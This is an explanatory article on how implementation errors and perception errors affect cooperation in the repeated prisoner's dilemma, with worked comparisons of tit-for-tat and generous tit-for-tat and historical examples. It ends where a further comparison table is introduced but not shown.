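# Implementation errors and perception errors in repeated cooperation

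## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and its standard strategies

When two players interact repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did last time. Expecting that response can make cooperation worthwhile even for a player that cares only about its own gain. Game theorists and evolutionary biologists study how two kinds of error affect this cooperation. An implementation error occurs when a player makes a move it did not intend, and a perception error occurs when a player mistakes its partner's move for a different one. Most of this work uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a small set of strategies for playing it.

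### The game

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D), and they cannot make binding agreements. The repeated version is as old as the game itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play it 100 times in a row in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners and a prosecutor to explain the game to psychologists.

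If both players cooperate, each gets the reward R, and if both defect, each gets the punishment P. If only one player defects, the defector gets the temptation T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The numbers below are the usual ones in this literature, with your payoff first and your partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | R = 3, R = 3 | S = 0, T = 5 |
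| **You defect** | T = 5, S = 0 | P = 1, P = 1 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. A player then scores more by defecting, whatever the partner does: 5 against 3 if the partner cooperates, 1 against 0 if the partner defects. So two players who each follow their own interest get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 by cooperating. Most authors add a second condition, 2R > T + S, which matters only when the game is repeated. It rules out games in which players would do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Here, taking turns gives each player 5 points every two rounds, compared with 6 for steady cooperation.

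Many calculations use a simpler special case, the donation game. A player who cooperates pays a cost c to give the partner a benefit b, with b larger than c, and a player who defects pays nothing and gives nothing. That makes T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the four payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1. The game is convenient because the cost of cooperating is c whatever the partner does. (In the table above, it is 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so those payoffs do not form a donation game.) Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, call games with this property additive. A player's total in such a game depends only on how often each side cooperated, not on which moves coincided.

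### Why repetition helps

Repetition alone is not enough to sustain cooperation between rational players. If both players know which round is the last, they defect in it as they would in a single game, because nothing they do there can affect the future. Their choices in the second-to-last round then cannot affect the last, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument assumes that the players are certain of each other's rationality at every step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people in long games of fixed length behave much as they do in games of uncertain length, except near the end.

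Theorists mostly avoid the problem by setting no fixed last round. After each round, another follows with probability δ, so the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. Alternatively, δ can be a discount factor, so that a point earned k rounds from now is worth δᵏ points today. The mathematics is nearly the same under both readings. Some biology papers write w for δ, and political scientists often call it the shadow of the future.

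Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect once and then defects for ever. If you always cooperate, your discounted total is 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which comes to 3/(1 − δ). If you defect now, you get 5 at once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9 these totals are 30 and 14, and cooperation wins easily. At δ = 0.4 they are 5 and about 5.7, and it loses. The two are equal at δ = 1/2, or in general at

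δ = (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is what a player gains today by defecting, and the denominator includes what the player loses in each later round. Since no response is harsher than permanent defection, no strategy can keep a selfish partner cooperating when δ is below this threshold. *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod, 2000) makes this point in favour of permanent defection before listing its faults. In the donation game the threshold becomes c/b, so the more a favour is worth relative to its cost, the less the players need to care about the future.

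### Strategies and the four-number notation

A strategy for the repeated game specifies the next move, or the probability of each move, for every possible history of play. Because histories can be long, the set of strategies is enormous, so researchers often restrict themselves to strategies that depend only on the last round.

A memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the last round. They are listed in the order R, S, T, P, which are the player's own payoffs when both cooperated (R), only the partner defected (S), only the player defected (T), and both defected (P). The opening move needs a separate instruction, and all the rules below except always-defect open with cooperation.

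| Strategy | Rule | Form (R, S, T, P) |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | Copy the partner's last move | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) | As tit-for-tat, but cooperate after a defection with probability f | (1, f, 1, f) |
| Pavlov | Cooperate if both made the same move last round | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Defect only if the partner defected in both of the last two rounds | none |
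| Grim trigger | Cooperate until the first defection, then never again | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Always-defect (AllD) | Defect | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

The last of the usual strategies is always-cooperate (AllC), written (1, 1, 1, 1). Tit-for-two-tats can't be written as four numbers because it depends on the previous two rounds. Contrite tit-for-tat doesn't fit the notation either, because it also tracks whether a defection was provoked.

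When two memory-one strategies meet, their eight cooperation probabilities determine the probability of moving from any outcome to any other. One player's S is the other's T, so if you have just been exploited, both players cooperate next with probability p_S × q_T, where p denotes your cooperation probabilities and q your partner's. From the transition probabilities, one can compute how often each outcome occurs in the long run, and so the average payoff.

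**Tit-for-tat** punishes each defection once and then lets the matter drop as soon as the partner cooperates again. This makes it a weaker deterrent than grim trigger. A player who defects against it can take 5, accept 0 in the next round while the partner hits back, and be on good terms again from the third round. Over the two rounds that brings 5, against 3 + 3δ for cooperating throughout, so the detour fails to pay only if δ is above 2/3. Axelrod's general condition is that δ must exceed both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S), and with these payoffs the second is the stricter. At δ = 0.6, then, a selfish player would cooperate with a partner who used grim trigger and would cheat one who used tit-for-tat. (In the donation game both fractions equal c/b, and the difference disappears.)

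**Generous tit-for-tat** raises the question of how much one can forgive before a partner starts to take advantage. When δ is close to 1 the answer is

f = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

The first term covers a single defection, which gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round if the partner punishes it, as happens with probability 1 − f. It brings no net gain as long as 3(1 − f) is at least 2, so f can be at most 1/3. The second term covers a player who always defects, earning 5 with probability f and 1 otherwise. That average is at most 3 as long as f is at most 1/2. The smaller limit applies, so f = 1/3 and the strategy is (1, 1/3, 1, 1/3), which is the form that *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives. The Stanford entry gives 25 per cent for the same payoffs, but its formula yields one third. For the donation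 game with any δ, *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe, 2024) puts the limit at 1 − c/(δb).

**Pavlov** is also called win-stay, lose-shift. A player repeats its last move after a good payoff (T or R) and switches after a bad one (S or P), which is equivalent to the rule in the table. Pavlov does badly against a partner who always defects, because the player cooperates every second round and averages half a point per round, while tit-for-tat would settle at 1.

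### Equilibrium and stability

Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other stays put. A single strategy is called a Nash equilibrium if it is a best response to itself. The only equilibrium in a single prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, but the repeated game has many. Always-defect is an equilibrium at any δ, grim trigger becomes one once δ passes 1/2, and tit-for-tat once δ passes 2/3. A group of results called the folk theorem shows that, with enough weight on the future, equilibria exist at every level of cooperation from none to complete. So the fact that a strategy is an equilibrium is only a weak reason to favor it.

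Pavlov narrowly fails to be an equilibrium with the running payoffs. Suppose a player defects in every round against a Pavlov partner. The partner answers the first defection with a defection, then returns to cooperation because both made the same move, and the cycle repeats. The defector collects 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, which averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation. But the 5 comes first, so any discounting makes defecting more profitable. Pavlov is an equilibrium if T + δP < R + δR, which the players can meet if T is somewhat below 5. In the donation game, the condition becomes δ > c/(b − c), so the benefit must be more than twice the cost.

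A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once a whole population uses it, no rare alternative can displace it by natural selection. If E(x, y) is the payoff of strategy x against strategy y, then i is evolutionarily stable when every other strategy j satisfies E(j, i) ≤ E(i, i) and, where the two are equal, E(i, j) > E(j, j). The second condition means that if j does as well against i as i does against itself, i must do better against j than j does against itself.

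Tit-for-tat fails the second part of that definition. In a population of tit-for-tat players, an unconditional cooperator behaves like everyone else and gets the same payoff, so selection does not eliminate it. Every strategy in the repeated game has some imitator that differs only in situations that never arise, so no strategy meets the definition if it is read strictly. Early papers contradict each other about which strategies are stable, and the Stanford entry attributes this to their use of different definitions. Boerlijst and colleagues adopt a common remedy, which is to suppose that players very occasionally make the wrong move, so that every situation eventually arises, and to ask whether departing from the rule in any of them would raise a player's payoff.

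Glynatsi and colleagues describe a cycle in simulations. Players close to tit-for-tat displace defectors, and the population then drifts towards greater generosity because generosity carries no penalty. Defectors return once generosity passes the limit given above. Nowak (2026) also holds, in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, that cooperation is never fully stable, though how long it lasts varies widely. In his simulations of the donation game, populations of 1,000 with fairly frequent mutation and strong selection spent nearly all their time cooperating, while populations of 100 tended to fail.

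### The tournaments

Much of tit-for-tat's fame comes from two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. He invited people to submit programs for the repeated game, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and matched every program with every other. Fourteen entries competed in the first tournament and 63 in the second. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both. Grim trigger came seventh in the first and 52nd in the second, where it did worst of all the programs that never defected first. Some opponents defected once as a test, and grim trigger never cooperated with them again.

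The result of the second tournament has held up, within limits. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the surviving Fortran programs and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the repetitions. A more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original, won 31 per cent, so a different program might have won Axelrod's tournament with other random numbers. The field also suited reciprocating strategies, since the programs cooperated in 75 per cent of their moves.

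Neither tournament included errors. Every program's chosen move took effect, and every program received an accurate report of its opponent's last move. Knight and colleagues count this among the main criticisms of Axelrod's study. Real players sometimes send the wrong order, miss a delivery that arrived, or blame a partner for a delay the partner did not cause. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) describe random errors in carrying out a choice as a common problem in real-world interactions.

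## How implementation errors and perception errors differ

A customer feels cheated whether the supplier ships the wrong goods or the customer overlooks a delivery that arrived on time. A supplier who shipped the wrong goods can find the mistake by checking the order book, but one whose delivery was overlooked will find nothing wrong there and won't know why the customer has stopped paying.

### From intention to observation

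In each round of a repeated game, a player's strategy specifies a move (the intention), the player makes a move (the action), and the partner perceives a move (the observation). If there are no errors, all three moves are the same.

An **implementation error** occurs when a player makes a different move from the one it intended, and both players see the move it made. A **perception error** occurs when a player sees a different move from the one its partner made, and the partner does not know this.

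Herrera and Kydd (2024), in *Don't Look Back in Anger*, give examples of both from international politics. Their example of an implementation error is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, during the Kosovo war, which killed three people and which the United States blamed on an outdated map. Both governments agreed that the bombs had hit the embassy, and only the American intention was open to doubt. Their example of a perception error is a hypothetical government that is fighting rebels, sees their attacks multiply, and concludes that a neighbouring state is helping them, when the rebels get their support elsewhere. The neighbour knows that it sent no help, so the two governments disagree about what the neighbour did.

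Errors can also make a player act, or appear to act, more cooperatively than it intended. A player may fail to carry out an intended defection, or the other player may not notice that it defected. Herrera and Kydd concentrate on errors that turn cooperation into defection, or make it look like defection, because these are the harmful ones.

For a memory-one strategy, the two errors change the four cooperation probabilities in different ways. Let e be the probability of an implementation error per move. A player that means to cooperate with probability p then actually cooperates with probability

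(1 − e)p + e(1 − p).

Now let e be the probability of a perception error per observation. The player carries out its moves correctly but sometimes responds to an outcome that did not happen. After mutual cooperation it should cooperate with probability p_R. If it mistakes the partner's cooperation for defection, it uses p_S instead, so overall it cooperates with probability

(1 − e)p_R + e·p_S.

In the same way, p_S mixes with p_R, and p_T and p_P mix with each other. A player who always cooperates has 1 in every entry, so perception errors don't affect them, but implementation errors still make them defect occasionally. Ioannou (2014) notes in *Asymptotic behavior of strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* that a player who always defects is also affected only by implementation errors.

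### What each player's record shows

Suppose Alice and Bob both play tit-for-tat and one error occurs in round 2. Either Bob defects by accident, or he cooperates but Alice sees a defection. The table shows what each player would write down. In each cell, the player's own move comes first, then the partner's move as the player saw it.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice's record, after either error** | C, C | C, D | D, C |
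| **Bob's record, after his implementation error** | C, C | D, C | C, D |
| **Bob's record, after Alice's perception error** | C, C | C, C | C, D |

Alice's record is the same whether Bob defected on purpose, defected by mistake, or cooperated and she misperceived his move. She can't tell these cases apart, and under tit-for-tat she defects in round 3 in all three.

The two errors differ in what Bob can learn from his record. After his own slip, his record matches Alice's in every round. When she defects in round 3, he can see that she is responding to his slip and that she just doesn't know it was unintended. After her misperception, his record shows that both cooperated in round 2, so her defection looks unprovoked. He can't tell whether she defected on purpose, slipped, or misread him, or whether she cooperated and he misread her.

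If players make only implementation errors, they share a public history: both hold the same record of moves, and both know that they do. Once perception errors are possible, each player has only a private history. That is so even in rounds where nobody makes a mistake, because a player whose record happens to match its partner's has no way of knowing that it matches. (Economists call this private monitoring, and it makes equilibria much harder to find.)

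The following table applies three tests to Bob's apparent defection in round 2.

| | Did the defection occur? | Who knows that something went wrong? | Do the records match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate defection** | Yes | Nothing went wrong | Yes |
| **Implementation error** | Yes | Bob | Yes |
| **Perception error** | No | Nobody | No |

The "nobody" in the last row refers to the moment of the error. When Alice defects in round 3, Bob learns that something is wrong, although he can't tell what. Alice still sees nothing odd because, as far as she knows, she was answering a defection and Bob should understand why. The working paper *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* uses "misperception" for imperfect observation of an adversary's actions and "misunderstanding" for uncertainty about the adversary's beliefs. A single perception error can easily cause both problems, because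 Alice is wrong about what Bob did and then about how he will interpret her reply.

### Where the distinction comes from

In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod lists the difficulty of implementing a choice and uncertainty about the other player's last move as separate things his model leaves out. He doesn't develop the contrast there.

In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) studied arms races of the 19th and 20th centuries that did not end in war. They asked how well unilateral restraint, tacit bargaining and negotiation could slow such a race when the rivals faced various kinds of uncertainty, including "problems of control", "imperfect intelligence" and "problems of interpretation". Herrera and Kydd, who describe the distinction as one between control and perception, credit Downs, Rocke and Siverson with introducing it. A problem of control arises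 when a leader orders cooperation but the bureaucracy mistakenly defects. A problem of perception arises when a leader believes that the state has cooperated but the other side sees a defection.

The terminology is not standardized. Game theorists often call an implementation error a "trembling hand", a term that goes back to the economist Reinhard Selten and that Boerlijst and colleagues also use. "Noise" can refer to either kind of error. Wu and Axelrod use it for random errors in implementing a choice, as do Au and Nau (2006) in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, which defines the noise level as the probability of executing a move other than the intended one. But in his 2000 essay, Axelrod describes grim trigger as vulnerable to noise because a player using it may mistakenly believe that the other player defected, which is a perception error.

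The psychologists Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002), in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, recognise the distinction but set it aside because experimental research on noise was still at an early stage. They define noise as a gap between intended and actual outcomes that the actor knows about and the partner doesn't. By the three tests above, this is an implementation error, because the partner actually receives less than the actor intended and the actor knows it.

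The Soviet downing of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in September 1983, which killed all 269 people aboard, has served as an example of both errors. The aircraft had strayed into Soviet airspace. According to Van Lange and colleagues, Wu and Axelrod used the case to illustrate noise, which in their paper means faulty implementation. Ioannou classes it as a misperception of the opponent's action. Faulty implementation fits the aircraft's being off course by mistake, while misperception fits the Soviet claim that it was on a spy mission. Ioannou's example of an implementation error alone is the 1968 crash of a nuclear-armed American bomber in Greenland.

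The loose vocabulary matters because a remedy for one type of error may fail against the other. Herrera and Kydd complain that later researchers studied both types without always noticing this. When a paper reports that a strategy "copes with noise", the reader has to check which type of error it covers.

### Which payoffs the players see

A model of perception errors also has to specify what players learn from their payoffs. Suppose that Alice and Bob both cooperate, but Alice sees a defection. With the usual payoffs, she receives 3, whereas she would have received 0 if Bob had defected. She knows her own move, so if she can see her true payoff, she can work out Bob's move and discover her mistake. Perception errors can persist only if something stops her from making this inference.

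Herrera and Kydd stop her by making her payoff follow the move she perceives. In the round she misperceives, Alice gets S and Bob gets R. They argue that people feel more injured by the same act when they perceive it as a violation. A poker player resents losing money to a cheat more than losing the same amount fairly. Likewise, if two states have agreed to stop at 1,000 warheads, each will accept a rival's increase from 990 to 1,000 but be outraged by an increase from 1,000 to 1,010, though the two are strategically almost identical.

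Ioannou instead calculates payoffs from the moves the players actually made, just as a customer who overlooks a parcel still owns its contents. The players in his model respond to the moves they believe they saw and never consult their scores. This method suits cases where the payoff is material and arrives late, or is hard to trace to one partner.

Results depend on whether payoffs follow the true moves or the perceived ones. If they follow the true moves, a misperception does harm only through how the players respond to it. If they follow the perceived moves, mistaking cooperation for defection also lowers the score immediately. Suppose two players always cooperate, and each mistakes cooperation for defection 10 per cent of the time. They average 3 points a round under the first rule and 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 under the second, although neither ever defects. A fall in scores under the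 second rule is therefore partly due to the rule itself, which makes it a less reliable measure of how well a strategy maintains cooperation.

A player using Pavlov as win-stay, lose-shift responds only to their own last move and payoff. If they see their true payoff, misperceiving the partner's move has no effect. Perception errors matter only if the player judges the last round by the moves they think they saw, or if their payoffs depend on those perceived moves.

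The payoff itself can also be the unreliable signal. Evans and Sesmero (2022), in *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that random variation in payoffs can lead players to infer the wrong action. Two farmers who share the work on a field may see only the harvest, and a bad harvest can come from bad weather or from a lazy partner. Players then can't correct the mistake by checking the payoff, because the mistake came from the payoff.

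### Borderline cases

Perception errors cause difficulty more because they are private than because they are wrong. Suppose that Bob sends a parcel, but the courier's website, which he and Alice both check, wrongly reports that he did not. No defection occurred, as in a perception error, but Bob knows that the report is false and that Alice has read it, so he can predict her response. His position is close to that of a player who has defected by accident. Economists call this arrangement public monitoring, and the players can base their strategies on the report because they both have it.

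A player may also be mistaken about its own move, which Ioannou treats as a separate type of error from implementation errors and misperceptions of the opponent. Suppose that Bob defects but afterwards believes that he cooperated. Alice records the round as C, D and Bob records it as C, C. Their records would be the same if Bob had cooperated and Alice had misperceived his move, so comparing them can't show whether he defected. The same problem arises if an official bungles an order and never tells the leader who gave it. A failure of control produces a shared record only if the player learns what was done on its behalf, so the definition of an implementation error requires both players to see the move.

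This third error affects some strategies but not others. Tit-for-tat does not depend on the player's own last move, so misremembering that move does no harm. Pavlov depends on whether the two players' last moves matched, so a mistake about either one reverses its choice. An error in carrying out the choice also reverses the move, and any two of these errors in the same round cancel out. If each of Ioannou's three errors occurs independently 10 per cent of the time, Pavlov produces the right move when there are no errors or exactly two, which happens with probability 0.729 + 0.027, or about 76 per cent.

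Suppose that Alice can see what Bob intended, as experimenters have arranged in some laboratory games. After an implementation error, she knows that he defected and that he did not mean to. Their records of both the move and the intention match, and she can let the matter drop without wondering whether he is testing her. Au and Nau's title asks whether a defection was accidental or intentional, and seeing Bob's intention answers that question. With perception errors, it is also possible that no defection occurred. If Alice mistakes Bob's cooperation for defection but sees his good intention, she will probably conclude that he defected by accident. Her record is still wrong, but the mistake no longer gives her a reason to punish him.

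A player can also defect against one partner because of what another partner did. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018), in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, consider a player, Bob, who plays separate repeated games with Alice and Charlie. Alice has just cooperated with him and Charlie has just defected. Under tit-for-tat Bob should cooperate with Alice, but with some probability he responds to her as he would to Charlie, and defects. Reiter and colleagues call this crosstalk.

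The classification depends on why Bob defects. If he has confused the two partners, he misremembers Alice's last move, which is a perception error that happens in memory. If he knows who did what and takes out his anger on Alice anyway, there is no error. His defection is deliberate and both of them record it correctly, though nothing in their shared history explains it to Alice. Reiter and colleagues use the same equations for both cases because the moves are the same.

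Crosstalk can spread from one game to others, whereas an implementation error affects only the game in which it occurs. In one simulation, a single unconditional defector played among 24 tit-for-tat players on a five-by-five grid, with a crosstalk rate of one half, and cooperation eventually died out everywhere. When the 24 forgave a third of defections, only the defector's neighbours suffered much. The number of partners also matters. In groups of 16 with the same level of forgiveness, the cooperators outscored a lone defector at crosstalk rates up to 0.85 if each player had two partners, but only up to 0.41 if everyone played everyone else. With two partners, a player's previous opponent is often also the current one, in which case crosstalk has no effect.

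### When both sides agree on what happened

The tests above assume that every move is either cooperation or defection and that players can only be wrong about which one they saw. Herrera and Kydd extend the idea of misperception to disputes over what counts as defection. For example, historians largely agree on the sequence of events that led to the First World War. The Allies held that Germany started it by invading Belgium, while Germans pointed to the earlier Russian mobilisation. A better view of the troop movements would not have resolved this, because the two sides disagreed about which act was the first defection.

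Their main case is the relationship between the United States and China after 1989. That June, the Chinese army cleared Tiananmen Square in Beijing after weeks of student protests. China's leaders regarded the protests as a Western attempt to overthrow the Communist Party, and therefore an unprovoked attack. American leaders saw a home-grown democracy movement and regarded the crackdown as the offence. President George H. W. Bush suspended arms sales and military visits, and Congress added further sanctions. In May 1994 President Bill Clinton stopped tying China's trade status to its human rights record. Neither government had apologised by then, and they have never agreed on who was to blame.

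The case is good evidence that two parties can resume cooperation without agreeing about the past. It is a less clear example of disagreement over rules alone, because Premier Li Peng also made a factual claim, telling his colleagues that CIA agents at the American embassy were advising the students. Herrera and Kydd think that many Chinese leaders probably believed their account, and that it also helped them stay in power. Any leaders who only pretended to see a defection did not make a perception error, which further complicates the case.

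Such disputes also don't fully match Herrera and Kydd's model. In the model, each act of cooperation has the same fixed chance of looking like a defection, so most misperceptions are isolated accidents. Two governments with different rules will disagree in the same way every time the same act comes up. However, basing payoffs on the perceived move makes more sense here than it did for the parcel, because there may be no true move to base them on. Better observation can't resolve these disagreements, but agreed rules can help. Herrera and Kydd mention the dispute procedures of the World Trade Organization, which identify the violations that a member may lawfully retaliate against.

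## Tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat under each error

Tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat respond only to the partner's last move, so the exact rate of cooperation under each type of error is easy to calculate. Implementation errors and perception errors reduce cooperation equally under tit-for-tat. Under generous tit-for-tat, perception errors reduce it less than implementation errors do, provided that players mistake defection for cooperation as often as the reverse.

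### Building the errors into a strategy

Let p be the probability that a player cooperates after its partner cooperated, and q the probability that it cooperates after its partner defected. Tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = 0, and generous tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q = f. Errors change these to effective probabilities, p′ and q′, which are the player's actual probabilities of cooperating given the partner's true move.

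| | p′ (partner cooperated) | q′ (partner defected) |
|---|---|---|
| **Implementation error** | (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) | (1 − e)q + e(1 − q) |
| **Perception error** | (1 − e)p + eq | (1 − e)q + ep |

These are the earlier formulas for memory-one strategies, written for players who ignore their own last move. *The Trembling Hand Approach to Automata in Iterated Games* (El Seidy, Arafat and Taha, 2013) applies both kinds of error to all 16 memory-one strategies that never randomise.

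The true moves form a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current state and on chance. The states are the four possible outcomes of a round. If the players err independently, the transition probabilities are calculated as they are without errors, with the effective probabilities p′ and q′ in place of p and q.

We can follow the true moves and ignore what each player believes about the past, even when perception errors leave the two players with different records. This works because a memory-one player uses each observation only once, to choose the next move. Alice's misreading affects later play only through any change it makes to her next move.

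Suppose both players use the same strategy and each cooperates a fraction x of the time in the long run. A player cooperates with probability p′ when its partner has cooperated and q′ when its partner has defected, so x = p′x + q′(1 − x). Solving for x gives

x = q′/(1 − p′ + q′).

*A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* (LaPorte and Nowak, 2023) uses the same formula for strategies without errors. The formula is undefined (0/0) for error-free tit-for-tat, because the outcome then depends entirely on the opening moves.

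### Tit-for-tat can't distinguish the errors

For tit-for-tat, both rows of the table give p′ = 1 − e and q′ = e. The player copies its partner's last move, so it makes the wrong move with probability e whether the error is in reading that move or in carrying out its own. The two errors therefore produce the same sequences of true moves with the same probabilities, except that perception errors start one round later because there is no previous move to misread in the first round.

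After a single error, Alice and Bob take turns defecting. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, call such feuds "long and costly vendettas". The feud lasts until another error occurs, which is equally likely to restore mutual cooperation or to start a run of mutual defection. One more error during mutual defection sets off the alternation again. In the long run each of the four outcomes takes up a quarter of the rounds, so with the usual payoffs each player averages

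(R + S + T + P)/4 = (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

The average is the same if payoffs follow the perceived moves, since those are also evenly split.

Cooperation between two tit-for-tat players settles at e/(e + e), or one half, however small the error rate e is. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, accordingly found that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. This applies to long games, though. If each player errs 1 per cent of the time, they cooperate for about 50 rounds on average before the first error, and the cooperation rate takes about 34 rounds to fall to 75 per cent. At one error per thousand moves, both times are about ten times as long. Two tit-for-tat players who meet for only 20 rounds will usually avoid a cycle of retaliation.

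An observer who sees only the true moves of two tit-for-tat players can't tell which type of error they are making. To find out, the observer would have to ask the players what they intended or what they saw. After an implementation error, the players' shared record shows who defected first, but tit-for-tat doesn't use that information.

The equivalence holds for any strategy with q = 1 − p. It also holds for memory-one strategies with both p_S = 1 − p_R and p_P = 1 − p_T. Pavlov is one of these, although it recovers from errors and tit-for-tat does not. Grim trigger and always-cooperate belong to neither group.

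### Generous tit-for-tat loses less to misperception

When two players use generous tit-for-tat with the usual f = 1/3 and the error rate is 1 per cent, implementation errors give p′ = 0.99 and q′ = 0.3367, so the players cooperate 0.3367/0.3467, or 97.1 per cent, of the time. Perception errors give p′ = 0.9933 and q′ = 0.34, and the players cooperate 98.1 per cent of the time. The gap grows with the error rate, as the table below shows.

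| Error rate e | Tit-for-tat, either error | Generous tit-for-tat, implementation errors | Generous tit-for-tat, perception errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 97.1% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 50% | 87.5% | 91.7% |
| 10% | 50% | 78.6% | 85.7% |

Counting the defections that follow one error explains the difference. If Bob slips, he has already defected once. Alice retaliates with probability 2/3, Bob answers her retaliation with probability 2/3, and so on, which makes

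1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + … = 3

defections on average. If Alice instead misreads Bob's cooperation, nobody has defected yet, and a third of the time nobody will, because she forgives the defection she thinks she saw. The other two thirds of the time she starts a feud of the same average length. So a misreading leads to 2 defections on average. With errors at 1 per cent, that suggests defection rates of about 3 and 2 per cent. The exact figures are slightly lower, at 2.9 and 1.9, because a further error occasionally ends a feud early.

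Two generous tit-for-tat players defect less under perception errors than under implementation errors, but they earn more only if payoffs depend on their true moves. In that case, with the usual payoffs, they average 2.98 per round under perception errors and 2.97 under implementation errors. If Alice instead receives the sucker's payoff whenever she believes Bob defected, the average under perception errors is 2.95.

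Much of the loss from a misreading falls on the partner. Suppose Alice misreads a tenth of Bob's moves, Bob reads all of hers correctly, and both play generous tit-for-tat with f = 1/3 in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Alice then cooperates 89.7 per cent of the time and Bob 93.1 per cent. If payoffs follow the true moves, Alice averages 1.90 points and Bob 1.76, compared with 2 each when neither errs. Bob scores lower because Alice avoids the cost of cooperating when she mistakenly punishes him.

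### How much forgiveness still deters defection

Forgiveness shortens feuds, but too much of it makes defection profitable, and errors lower the level at which this happens. Suppose Bob plays the undiscounted donation game with a generous Alice. Cooperating lowers his payoff by c this round but raises the probability that she cooperates next round from q′ to p′, which adds b(p′ − q′) to his expected payoff. Alice responds only to his last move, so his choice affects only her next one. He therefore gains nothing by defecting as long as b(p′ − q′) ≥ c.

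Under either error, p′ − q′ = (1 − 2e)(1 − f). Substituting this into the condition gives

f ≤ 1 − c/(b(1 − 2e)).

Both types of error weaken the link between what Bob does and how Alice responds, and by the same factor. But if payoffs depend on the perceived moves, Bob also fails to benefit when he misreads one of Alice's favours. The factor 1 − 2e then enters the formula squared, so the limit is tighter for perception errors.

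Errors make forgiveness more useful, but they also lower the share of defections Alice can forgive while still deterring defection. With b = 3 and c = 1 and payoffs that follow the true moves, this limit is 66.7 per cent without errors, 66.0 per cent at an error rate of 1 per cent, and 58.3 per cent at 10 per cent. It reaches zero at an error rate of one third, and beyond that even tit-for-tat fails to deter defection.

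A player who ignores errors when setting its generosity can therefore be slightly too generous. If Alice forgives 65 per cent of defections and nobody errs, Bob's cooperation brings him back 3 × 0.35 = 1.05 points for each point he gives up. With a 5 per cent error rate, it brings back only 0.945, and he does better by defecting. In LaPorte and Nowak's model of evolution, a rare newcomer outscores the existing population by being more cooperative if this return is above one point, and by being less cooperative if it is below one.

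Very rare errors hardly change the limit. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* reports a similar result for strategies that respond to several of the partner's past moves. When implementation errors are vanishingly rare, almost all the strategies that support full cooperation in equilibrium remain approximate equilibria.

Molander concluded that a player can add some unconditional generosity without risking exploitation. In the donation game, this holds in the sense that a partner can't earn more by defecting, but the generous player can still lose points to a partner who defects anyway. With b = 3, c = 1, f = 1/3 and no errors, a permanent defector earns 1 point per round, less than the 2 it could earn by cooperating, while the generous player loses a third of a point per round.

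### When misperception does defeat generosity

For equal and symmetric error rates, the calculations above show that generosity can repair the damage from a perception error, even though the error leaves the players with conflicting records. Generous tit-for-tat forgives defections at random, whether they were deliberate, accidental or misperceived. Alice therefore doesn't have to discover her mistake, and Bob doesn't have to understand why she punished him. Boerlijst and colleagues call the strategy "error-proof" because it quickly corrects a mistaken defection, and this works equally well when the first defection was a response to a defection that never happened.

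The conclusion has more force if players misread cooperation as defection but never the reverse. Herrera and Kydd's model makes this assumption. Then p′ = 1 − e(1 − f) and q′ = f, and the cooperation rate becomes

f/(f + e(1 − f)).

Tit-for-tat never forgives a defection, so its forgiveness probability f is zero. Symmetric errors sometimes end a run of retaliation by making a defection look like cooperation. One-sided errors never do this, so two tit-for-tat players eventually reach mutual defection and stay there, earning 1 point per round instead of the 2.25 they average under symmetric errors. Forgiveness keeps cooperation high only if f is large compared with the error rate e. If the two are equal and small, the players cooperate only about half the time.

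Implementation errors can be one-sided too. In *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in “Noisy” Situations*, Klapwijk and Van Lange call it "negative noise" when a partner behaves less cooperatively than intended. The next table compares all four cases at an error rate of 5 per cent. In the one-sided columns, errors affect only cooperative moves.

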